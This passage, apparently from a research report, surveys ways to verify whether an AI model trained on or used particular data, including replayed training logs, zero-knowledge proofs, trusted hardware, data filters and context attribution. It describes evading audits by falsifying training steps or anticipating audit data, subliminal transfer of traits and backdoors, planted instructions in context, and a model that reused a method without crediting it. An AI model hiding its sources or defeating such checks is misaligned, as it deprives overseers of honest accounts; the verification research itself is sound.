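$$(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 1\%$, the chance that 300 false steps all escape detection is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, while a single false step escapes 99% of the time. If an observer initially thought it 50% likely that the developer had hidden 300 false steps, a clean certificate would lower that to about 5%. If the suspicion were of a single false step, it would stay at almost 50%.

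The developer decides how many training steps use a person's data. If 300 chats are scattered over 300 batches, the developer has to falsify 300 steps to hide them. But a batch for a large model can hold thousands of passages, so all 300 chats might fit into one, leaving only one step to falsify. To have a 95% chance of catching that step, the program would have to replay 95% of the run, which would nearly double the computation.

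In their experiments, Liu and Sharma added, removed and swapped passages during training. Detection was nearly certain once the changes reached the amounts that other researchers had found sufficient to poison a model, or alter its behaviour with planted text. Detection rates closely matched predictions. Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over the run, which favours detection by random replay.

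The paper's theorems also consider a trainer who chooses the changes to avoid detection, and there the guarantee is much weaker. A replay compares the fingerprint and the whole optimizer state, but only one randomly chosen parameter. If a trainer keeps the optimizer state correct and changes a few parameters without changing the fingerprint, a replay catches this only by picking one of those parameters. The guaranteed chance of catching such a step is therefore only about

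$$p \times \frac{G}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the model and $G$ is the smallest number that such a change must alter. With a fingerprint of 20 directions, $G$ is 21. For 2.02 billion parameters and $p = 1\%$, the guarantee is about one in ten billion, and 300 such steps barely improve it.

An undeclared chat would probably be far from this worst case. Training on different data normally changes the running averages in the optimizer state, and the replay compares these in full, so 1% is the more relevant figure. Liu and Sharma also altered finished models in many ways, and the alterations that the fingerprint missed hardly affected the models' outputs. Those results are experimental, though, and a developer who cites the theorems can claim only the weaker guarantee.

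### The attestation program

The certificate is made on the trainer's own computer, so its value depends on the attestation program, which checks the other software and signs the records. Liu and Sharma distribute this program as scrambled code with secret keys hidden inside. They assume that the trainer cannot imitate the program, extract its code, or modify it without breaking the certificate. Anyone who could do any of these could sign a false log.

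Liu and Sharma did not commission a full security audit, but they asked an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, to produce a valid certificate for a model with undeclared training data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. This is weak evidence that the scheme would withstand a company with a strong motive and many engineers. A more secure design would have the attestation program produce a cryptographic proof of its own execution, but Liu and Sharma chose scrambled code for speed.

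The system also allows only one attempt per run and treats an abandoned run as a failure. Without this rule, a dishonest trainer could repeat the run until the random draws missed every false step. Liu and Sharma estimate that this would take 100 attempts on average, but the formula above gives about 20 for a trainer with 300 false steps. A trainer with one false step would usually succeed the first time.

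The system also has to limit the size of the training program, because a program containing a hidden copy of a book could train on it without listing it as data. To use the certificate, a verifier needs the model's starting and final parameters, so that they can compute the parameters' fingerprints and find them in the chain. Someone who can only chat with a closed model doesn't have these parameters, and would have to trust an auditor to confirm that the certificate belongs to that model.

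### Can a log be false?

The strongest objection to training logs is data forging, in which someone lists substitute batches in place of the real ones. In the proof by Thudi and colleagues, the substitutes reproduce each training step only to within a small error, so a forged log passes only if the verifier accepts errors of that size.

Teodora Baluta and colleagues replied in 2023 that a verifier need not accept any error. They argued that repeating a step with the original software, hardware and random seeds gives exactly the same numbers, so any difference is a sign of cheating. They also proved that existing forging methods cannot achieve an error of exactly zero.

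Suliman and colleagues consider a zero threshold unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable. Computers round the result of each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and different chips add numbers in different orders. A genuine log may therefore fail an exact check. Suliman and colleagues propose comparing forging errors with these hardware differences, which earlier work on forging had not measured.

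They trained four small models, the largest with 5.7 million parameters, and recomputed every step ten times. With 32-bit numbers, the largest difference was about $10^{-6}$. They then tried the existing forging methods and compared the errors:

| What the false log replaces | Number format | Forging error compared with hardware noise |
|---|---|---|
| A whole batch | 32-bit or float16 | At least 10,000 times as large |
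| A whole batch | bfloat16 | About 100 times as large |
| One example in a batch | 32-bit or float16 | From 10 to nearly 100,000 times as large |
| One example in a batch of 100 | bfloat16 | About the same, or 10 times as large |

A verifier who has measured the noise could therefore detect most of these forgeries, but the right threshold depends on the hardware. In one test, repeating a run on the same graphics processor gave no error, while repeating it on a different model of processor gave an error of about $10^{-6}$. A verifier who did not know which hardware the developer had used might reject an honest log.

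The last row of the table is the most relevant to a dispute over one private chat. Developers often train language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds heavily, and their batches are usually much larger than 100 examples, which makes one example's contribution even smaller. But the forging errors varied greatly during training and were smallest where the model already predicted the example well, which would make a distinctive text harder to replace than a routine one. Nobody has reported the same measurements for a large language model.

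Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approach the question mathematically. They consider all the data points whose effect on the parameters is within $\epsilon$ of a target's effect, and show that under certain conditions the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as

$$\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the data and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d-r$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, this factor is $10^{-100}$. Random draws would then almost never produce a usable substitute, and one that a developer constructed on purpose would probably look unlike ordinary data. But the theory describes continuous data without unusual clusters, whereas collections of text contain many near-copies. A second copy of the same article would be an ordinary-looking and nearly perfect substitute.

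The forging results are a strong objection to logs that a developer produces only on request, but a weaker one to logs committed step by step during training. Existing forging methods rewrite a log after training has finished, which is much harder if the developer had to publish hashes during the run. Training Witnesses can send its records to an outside server as training proceeds, and it replays steps on the original machine, where the verifier can demand a much closer match. A developer could still look for a substitute batch before each step, but the substitute would have to reproduce the real update almost exactly, and the search could not delay the run.

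### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replay checks only a sample of training steps, so it usually misses a single false one. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs, and it can cover every step. A developer could use one to prove that a committed model resulted from running a known training program on a committed dataset, while keeping both the model and the data secret.

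To make such a proof, the developer converts the model's numbers to integers and expresses the training step as equations that hold only if every operation was correct. The verifier sends random challenges, and a developer whose calculation is false has a negligible chance of answering them all correctly. A common technique, sumcheck, checks a sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. Operations that are hard to write as equations, such as exponentials, are checked against tables of permitted inputs and outputs.

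Checking a proof is fast, but making one takes far more computation than the training itself, because the developer has to account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one LoRA fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 TB of processor memory in total, and fits on a single 80 GB chip only because the program handles one layer at a time.

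Researchers have still made rapid progress on proofs of training. *zkDL* (2023) introduced an early proof system that can prove each training update to a neural network with 10 million parameters in less than a second. *VeriLoRA* (2025) extended such proofs to fine-tuning language models with billions of parameters. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a finished model and then proves what score it gets on texts that an auditor chooses, without having to prove the training steps.

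| System | Model | What it proves | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image network, 10.1 million parameters | One training step | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | Language models, 3 to 13 billion parameters | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 122 to 249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | A finished model's score on chosen text | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | Language model, 13 billion parameters | A finished model's score on chosen text | 131 seconds |

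Proving a fine-tuning step with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as running it. Proving a run of 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks on one processor, while the run itself would take well under an hour. That could be acceptable in a dispute over a small fine-tuning set, but proving the main training of a frontier model this way would require far too much computation. The zkLLMPoT times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations.

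zkLLMPoT proves only a score, so it cannot show which data the developer used. An auditor could use it to obtain a model's true loss on a disputed text without seeing the parameters. This would stop the developer from lying about the loss, but the loss would still be poor evidence that the model was trained on the text if the text appeared only once in the training data.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that a proof of training also reveals the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the public procedure for checking the proof contains it. The developer would have to prove separately that the disputed record is absent from the committed dataset.

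Showing that a particular answer came from the certified model requires another proof. Xia and colleagues cite a proving time of about 13 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model processing 2,048 tokens. They also list a company's report of proving 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, so the time needed to prove answers may be falling much faster than the time needed to prove training.

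### Trusted hardware

A developer can avoid most of this computation by training on chips with a trusted execution environment. The chip isolates a program from the rest of the computer and signs a statement identifying the software it loaded. An outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's keys. If that software hashes each batch of training data as it trains the model, the signed hashes could serve as a training log.

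The slowdown from confidential computing is now small. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters on eight processors and found that it slowed training by 10% to 13%, almost all of it from encrypting traffic between processors. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) had reported a far larger slowdown. On four processors, training took 8.68 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, which better settings reduced to about three times. The two studies used different models and chips, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress.

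Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, tested speed but not security. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), manufacturers have moved towards trusted hardware that runs fast but gives up resistance to physical attacks. This matters when the developer is the suspect, because a developer with its own data centre has physical access to the chips. The evidence is stronger if an independent cloud company holds the hardware, although the verifier must then trust that company as well as the chip's manufacturer.

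Older graphics processors have no such protection. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes keeping the model's state and the checking program on a small trusted processor, while ordinary graphics processors do the heavy computation. The trusted processor then recomputes random pieces of their work. This protects the checking program better than scrambled code does, but it can miss rare false steps because it checks only a sample.

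### Proofs of unlearning

Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a developer retrained a model without certain records, which is called exact unlearning. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attaches a secret bit to every record. Each training calculation combines the record with its bit, so setting the bit to zero removes the record from the retraining. The developer commits to the bits and proves that the new model resulted from training on the remaining data. Other data contributors cannot see which records the developer deleted, or how many. The same method can remove part of a record, such as a face in a photograph.

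A developer who could choose the batches could still forge such a proof. Wang and colleagues therefore select the batches with random numbers that anyone can verify and the developer cannot control. They also require a second proof to identify any remaining record whose effect on the parameters is almost the same as the deleted record's.

Wang and colleagues leave open what should happen to a flagged record. If two people supplied the same photograph and one asks for deletion, removing only that person's copy will leave most of the photograph's influence in the model. Removing both copies would override the other person's wishes, and a malicious user could exploit such a rule to have other people's data removed.

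The tests used very small models. For a neural network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, proving one training step on 50 examples took 0.94 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.2 seconds. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps. These results show that the design works, but they are little help in estimating how long it would take to prove unlearning for a language model.

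### Committing before the audit

A correct proof can still certify something misleading if the developer knows the auditor's questions in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine published schemes for certifying a private model's accuracy, fairness or differential privacy (a limit on how much any one record can affect the result). Three were vulnerable to a developer who prepared for the audit, and another three were vulnerable if the auditor used public test data, as the schemes' descriptions suggested. In one demonstration, a model was certified as over 99% accurate on the audit data but scored below 30% on new data of the same kind.

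The cryptography in these schemes worked as intended, but the developer had trained the model to do well on the particular examples the auditor would use, and then truthfully proved that it did. Preventing this requires the developer to commit to the model and its training data before the auditor draws fresh test data, as in zkLLMPoT.

None of the nine schemes certifies that a model did not train on certain data, but the same rule applies to tests of whether it did. If Anthropic knew which of Mestre's chats an auditor would test, it could adjust the model to have an ordinary loss on those chats before committing to the model. A membership test would then find nothing, even with a proof that the auditor ran it correctly. The auditor should also avoid reusing test data that an earlier audit revealed.

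### Paraphrases, base models and missing logs

Even a true and complete log can fail to reveal that the model learned from someone's work, because hashes match only exact text. If the hashes cover runs of 50 tokens, changing one token in every 50 would hide a chat from the search, as would paraphrasing, translating or summarizing it. An auditor needs access to the text itself to look for altered versions, and can then use the hashes to confirm that the developer has handed over the same data it trained on.

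A log may also start too late, because developers often fine-tune a base model that they or another company trained earlier. Training Witnesses certifies nothing about what the starting parameters already contain. Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier can inspect those parameters for hidden information, but for a model with billions of parameters, this is the same problem that makes unlearning hard to verify. A claim about the finished model needs an unbroken series of logs back to random starting values. If another model wrote some of the training text, the log would list that text but not the data that the other model had learned from.

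Most existing models have no log of this kind. Liu and Sharma describe their system as the first to certify training at billion-parameter scale with practical overhead, and nobody can add step-by-step commitments to a finished run. A developer can still commit now to the data files and ordinary logs it has kept. This would stop it from altering them during a dispute, but would not show that they were complete when it committed to them.

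## Keeping data out in advance

Developers who expect questions about whether a model relied on particular data can arrange training so that a later denial is true. They can filter the data out, train only on text from before a certain date, or use differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model.

### Filters and what they miss

The simplest filter deletes exact copies of a listed text, but it misses any copy with even one changed character. This is why, when Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues retrained a model without exact copies, the model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences.

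A fuzzy filter deletes texts that overlap enough with a listed one. A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity of the sets $A$ and $B$ of short word runs in the two texts:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A 100-word passage has 96 runs of five words. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 91 of 101 distinct runs and $J$ is 0.90. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would delete the altered copy. But changing every fifth word leaves no run intact, so $J$ is zero and the filter misses the copy, although most of the words are the same. A fuzzy filter's miss rate therefore depends on how people altered the text.

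A classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to recognise a subject, can catch a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) combined a classifier with a keyword filter to keep biology relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data. A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject, and the keyword filter flagged every document that contained at least two of them. On labelled test documents, the keyword filter caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The classifier then reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The results depended heavily on the classifier's threshold. Together, the two filters removed 5% of the documents in the last stage of training at one setting and 2% at another.

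A filter that misses 2% of the documents on a subject may be acceptable for suppressing that subject, but the misses undermine a claim that the data was absent. If a million documents in a corpus discussed the subject, 20,000 would get through. The true miss rate may well be higher, because the test documents were mostly scientific papers and machine-written rewrites of them, and web pages are more varied.

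### How well filtered knowledge stayed out

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strong filter used the keyword list alone and removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training data. The weak filter differed only in the last 50 billion tokens, where the classifier reviewed the flagged documents.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter | Guessing |
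|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered biology, multiple choice | 43% | 35% | 34% | 25% |
| Filtered biology, each answer scored separately | 36% | 24% | 27% | 25% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 45% | 43% | 45% | 25% |

Filtering reduced the models' scores to about the level of guessing when they could not compare the answer options with each other. The multiple-choice scores stayed about ten points above that level. Some of that gap may come from leftover knowledge, but a model can also pick the right answer from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped 405 questions that three other models answered correctly without seeing the question, and the strongly filtered model got 49% of those right.

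The filtered knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the subject, more than ten times as much as models given treatments meant to remove the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the post-training treatments. A model that never learned something is thus much more likely to pass a relearning test than one that has unlearned it. The filtered models could still answer well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

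A developer can keep private chats out of the training data without recognising their text, by excluding everything from a given account or product. This is the most reliable kind of filter, and it is the kind Anthropic described when it said it did not train Claude on users' input. It does not exclude the same information when it comes from another source.

### Models with a cutoff date

A cutoff date for training data excludes every later description of an event, however it is worded. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several model families with such cutoffs. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, so researchers can test forecasts on a model whose training data predates the outcome. Ranke-4B has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

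In practice, text from after the cutoff date gets into the training data. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits, but the model still gave answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both to volumes of long-running series that the library had catalogued under the year the series began. Another team's model, Talkie-1930, correctly identified who was US president in 1936.

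Modern information can also enter a model when developers teach it to follow instructions, because they usually do this with text from modern models. Luo and colleagues restricted responses to words from a source passage written before 1913 and a short list of function words. A modern model still wrote the first 1,000 instructions, although people checked them.

To look for leaks, Luo and colleagues first measured how well each model predicted descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. They used bits per byte, the negative base-2 logarithm of the text's probability divided by its length in bytes, so higher values mean worse prediction. The values rose around the cutoff for the historical models but stayed flat for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model. An average can hide a few leaked events, so they also asked the models directly about 1,744 events. In the table, an answer counts as correct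 if it gave true information beyond the question, even with the wrong year.

| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM's perfect result is almost no evidence that later text was kept out, because the model also failed on nearly every event it could have read about. TypewriterLM showed knowledge of about a fifth of the earlier events. If later events had leaked into its training data as thoroughly as earlier ones were covered, the test would have missed about four in five of them.

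Another common check compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. A drop suggests the model trained on the earlier questions. But *Test of Time* (2025) reports no such drop for eight models on mathematics and physics questions spanning 26 months. That could mean the models had not trained on the earlier questions, or that training on them did not help.

Text can also leak an answer without containing the question. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes how a model asked to forecast a recession may have learned the outcome from later text on other matters, such as an article about the recovery. Telling the model to ignore what happened after a certain date does not reliably work. Zhang (2026), in *TEMPO*, found that such prompts fail when the later knowledge is closely related to the prediction. Special training reduced the leakage rate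 from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

### A method the models had not seen

A cutoff also lets researchers test whether a model can discover something for itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Sol's technique achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

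Before Epoch AI finished its report, OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO or say it had built on existing work, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments.

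A model's own account of where an idea came from is poor evidence, and a log of what the model did can be much better. A low score is not good evidence that the model lacked the relevant information, because Fable 5 still fell short of the original result when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

Anthropic could run a similar test on the enzyme discovery by repeating the search with an older version of Claude whose training data ended before the Copenhagen team first mentioned the repeats in a chat. If that version also singled out the array, this would be good evidence that a model can find it without the chats. If it did not, the reason might only be that the older model is less capable.

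### Differential privacy

Differential privacy lets the data in but limits its effect. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition. Let $M$ be a training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be any two datasets that differ in one record. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $B$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in B] + \delta$$

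This is the same inequality as the one for approximate unlearning, except that it compares training with a record to training without it. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.72. If the data contains ten copies of the record, removing each copy can change the probability by up to that factor, so removing all ten can change it by a factor of up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The actual effect may be far smaller, but the guarantee does not rule out an effect that large.

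The limit also applies to everything the model later produces, since answering a question or fine-tuning on other data cannot weaken the guarantee. No test of a finished model offers anything so general. But an $\varepsilon$ of 1 allows a larger effect than many people would expect. With $\delta = 0$, the definition implies

$$P_D(E) - P_{D\setminus z}(E) \le (1-e^{-\varepsilon})\,P_D(E)$$

so a record $z$ can account for up to 63% of the probability of an output $E$ when $\varepsilon = 1$. An output with a probability of 30% might have had a probability of only 11% without the record. To keep the record's share below 10%, $\varepsilon$ has to be about 0.1.

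Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how each training step works. The program computes each example's gradient separately, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise to their sum. The fixed length limits how far any one example can move the parameters, and the noise hides most of that movement, along with some of what the developer wants the model to learn.

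The leading example is Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model. At its release, it was the largest language model with public weights trained from the start with differential privacy. Its guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ with $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. When researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples, it did not reproduce the next 50 tokens of any of them, even approximately, whereas all the ordinary Gemma models had memorised some.

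Training this way greatly reduced accuracy. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On easy school science questions, it scored 52% against 71%. Its developers compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Frontier models are much larger, and losing this much accuracy would make most of them uncompetitive.

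The guarantee is also weaker for longer or repeated text, because it protects single sequences of 1,024 tokens. A chat of 5,000 tokens spans at least five sequences, so the limit for the whole chat is at least $e^{10}$, the same factor of 22,000. Each repeat counts separately too, and the training mixture included some documents up to seven times. The limit for a short document that appeared seven times is $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million. For a novel or a year of chats, the formal guarantee is meaningless, although the memorisation test suggests that the real protection is much better.

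Some developers apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which takes less computation. This protects the fine-tuning data but not the much larger main training set.

### Summaries, synthetic text and teacher models

A novel can reach a model through reviews that quote it, study guides that summarise it, and forum posts that retell the plot. A filter for the novel's text will catch long quotations but miss most summaries. Training only on documents from before the novel's publication excludes all of these, provided the documents are dated correctly. Differential privacy limits the influence of each review as a separate record, so the model can still learn the plot from a thousand reviews together.

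Developers also commonly train a student model on text that a teacher model produced, or on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each token. If the teacher trained on a private record, its outputs may pass the information on in different words. To address this, developers have to apply differential privacy to the teacher's training, because applying it to the student's training would protect only the teacher's texts, not the records the teacher trained on. The teacher's guarantee then also covers a student that learned only from that teacher.

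Checking the teacher's text for the information is not always enough either. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Instruct the teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
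2. Delete every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune the student on about 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats, although it has trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for students that start from the same parameters as the teacher. Under certain conditions, a training step on the teacher's outputs on any subject moves such a student towards the teacher. They found no transfer between models with independent starting parameters.

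Later studies disagree about how much the effect depends on the conditions. Nief and colleagues found it fragile. It was strongest when the added LoRA weights were of intermediate size and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers at baseline, and in 50% after fine-tuning when the test used the same standing instructions as the fine-tuning, but in only 13% when the test had none. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a teacher generating such data behaves much like a random network. On this view, the student can acquire the trait only if it shares the teacher's starting parameters, and shuffling the numbers destroys the signal because a random network does not preserve meaning from input to output.

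Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions to several of these conditions. Using mostly small Pythia and OLMo models, they counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, and by how much its probability rose in those cases:

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every comparison student | Median rise in those runs |
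|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

All three results were statistically significant, so transfer does not require shared starting parameters or even a shared architecture. But it was usually weak without them, and the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after such long training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights of a Pythia model. In another experiment, they replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws with the same frequencies, which kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A filter that checks one document at a time could hardly detect a signal made up of slightly unusual frequencies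 across thousands of documents.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that, besides preferences, students can acquire learned skills and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off), though never as fully as the teacher. For one skill, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, the effect was significant only when students had the teacher's probabilities as well as its text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify acquired traits from the student's LoRA weights, without access to its training data.

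These experiments are only weak evidence that a specific scientific observation could pass through unrelated text. A teacher that had learned about the repeat array would be far more likely to pass it on through text that describes it. But the experiments do show that a developer cannot rule out a teacher's influence by finding nothing suspicious in the teacher's text. They also show that the risk is greatest when both models come from the same base model, as successive versions of one company's model may.

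### What an outsider has to take on trust

| Approach | What an honest developer can claim | What an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The listed texts and close copies were not in the data, apart from a measured share of misses | That the filter ran on all the data at every stage, and that its miss rate holds for this kind of text |
| Cutoff date | The model did not learn from anything written after the date, apart from misdated text | The dates of the documents, and the sources of any later fine-tuning data |
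| Differential privacy | No single unit changed the probability of any output by more than the stated limit | That the program added the noise, and that the unit covers all of a person's data |

A cutoff is the easiest of these methods for outsiders to check, since anyone can ask a model about later events. A correct answer can reveal that later data got in, but a wrong answer is only weak evidence that none did. Outsiders can also try to make a filtered model produce the removed material, but the membership tests that work without the developer's help are too weak to rule out that the model saw a text once. With differential privacy, nobody can tell from a model's answers whether the developer added the right amount of noise. For both filtering and differential privacy, stronger assurance would have to come from training records or cryptographic proofs that the program ran as described.

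Excluding user chats by account would be enough for Anthropic to say truthfully that one version of Claude was not trained on them. To rule out indirect influence as well, Anthropic would have to show that it also excluded the chats from the training data of every model that wrote or graded training text for that version.

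## Information the model receives while answering

A model can use a record that was kept out of its training if the record appears in its context, which is all the text the model receives for the task. The model computes its answer from this context and from its parameters, which are set during training. A developer who says "the model was not trained on it" is therefore making a claim only about the parameters. The context is much easier to check than the parameters because it is ordinary text that someone can save, search and edit.

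### Ways into an answer

| Route | How the information arrives | What is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A user types it, or the operator puts it in a system prompt (standing instructions) | Users usually cannot see the system prompt |
| Retrieved documents | Software searches a collection and pastes the best matches into the context | The user may see only the answer |
| Tools | The model writes a request, such as a database query, and software adds the result to the context | The result may contain more than the model asked for |
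| Stored memory | Software saves notes from earlier conversations and inserts them into later ones | A note may outlast the chat it came from |
| Other agents | One agent's output becomes another's input | The second agent's log does not show where the first got the information |
| Human direction | People choose the question, the data and the leads to follow | They can use what they know without writing it down |

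A company could truthfully say that it never trained on a user's chats even if its software pasted a summary of them into a later prompt. Information that comes from human direction is the hardest to check because some of it never passes through the model. For example, a scientist who has heard of an unpublished result might tell agents to look beside a particular enzyme, and that instruction would appear in the context. But if the scientist instead picks whichever of the agents' candidates matches the rumour, the context won't show why it was chosen.

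### The removal test

To find out whether an answer depended on something in the context, a tester can delete it, ask again and see whether the answer changes. If $c$ is the context, $s$ the deleted piece and $E$ the output of interest, the effect of $s$ is

$$\Delta_s = \Pr(E \mid c) - \Pr(E \mid c \setminus s)$$

with the same parameters in both terms. For a short question, the few dozen answers on each side that it takes to tell 30% from 3% are a few minutes' work, whereas the same comparison for a training record takes dozens of training runs. The result also applies to the very model that gave the answer, while retraining shows only how new models behave on average. A tester who can read token probabilities does not even need repeated answers, because the model assigns a definite probability to the original wording with $s$ and another without it.

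*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the text that caused a model's statement from text that supports it. Citations in a chatbot's answer are usually meant to point to supporting text. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement, nothing in the context supports it, but a removal test can still find the sentence that led to it.

### ContextCite

Deleting the sentences of a long context one at a time takes one run for each sentence. ContextCite needs fewer runs because it deletes many sentences at once:

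1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw random subsets, keeping each source with a probability of one half.
3. For each subset, compute the probability $p$ that the model produces the original statement.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds of the statement from the list of sources kept.

The formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if source $j$ is in the subset and 0 if it is not. The weight $w_j$ is the source's score. The fitting method, called the lasso, penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement typically depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Datamodels apply the same kind of linear formula to training examples, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes, but there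 every subset requires a new training run.

Suppose a context has three sentences. A describes an array of DNA repeats, B lists the genes beside it, and C names the sequencing machine. C makes no difference, and the other two change the probability of a statement about the array as follows:

| Sentences kept | Probability of the statement | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 2% | −3.9 |
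| B | 12% | −2.0 |
| A | 50% | 0.0 |
| A and B | 88% | 2.0 |

Adding A raises the log-odds by about 3.9 whether or not B is present, and adding B raises them by about 1.9. The penalty shrinks these values slightly to give the weights for A and B, and C gets a weight of zero. The same formula would fit the raw probabilities badly, because B adds 10 percentage points without A and 38 with it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small language models that answered questions about documents and summarised news articles. With 32 subsets, it matched or beat every alternative they tried, including deleting one sentence at a time. Attention weights, which determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier token, worked nearly as well for one model but poorly for the other. In another experiment, the researchers planted malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked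 the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This result is encouraging because the true source was known, but an instruction designed to take over an answer is easier to find than a fact that only slightly influences it.

*AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to speed up one-at-a-time deletion, such as using a smaller model to discard unpromising sources first. These methods use less computation but are somewhat less accurate.

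### Where removal misleads

As with training documents, deleting one of two copies of a note doesn't show whether the model relied on it, because the other copy remains. ContextCite does better because a quarter of its random subsets of the context lack both copies. If either copy raises the probability of a statement from 2% to 90%, a fit over all the subsets gives each copy a weight of about 3 in log-odds. With ten copies, ContextCite would probably fail too. A random subset omits all ten only once in 1,024 draws on average, so there is a 97% chance that none of 32 subsets does. Searching the context for copies and paraphrases and deleting them together solves the problem. This is feasible for a context but much harder for trillions of words of training data.

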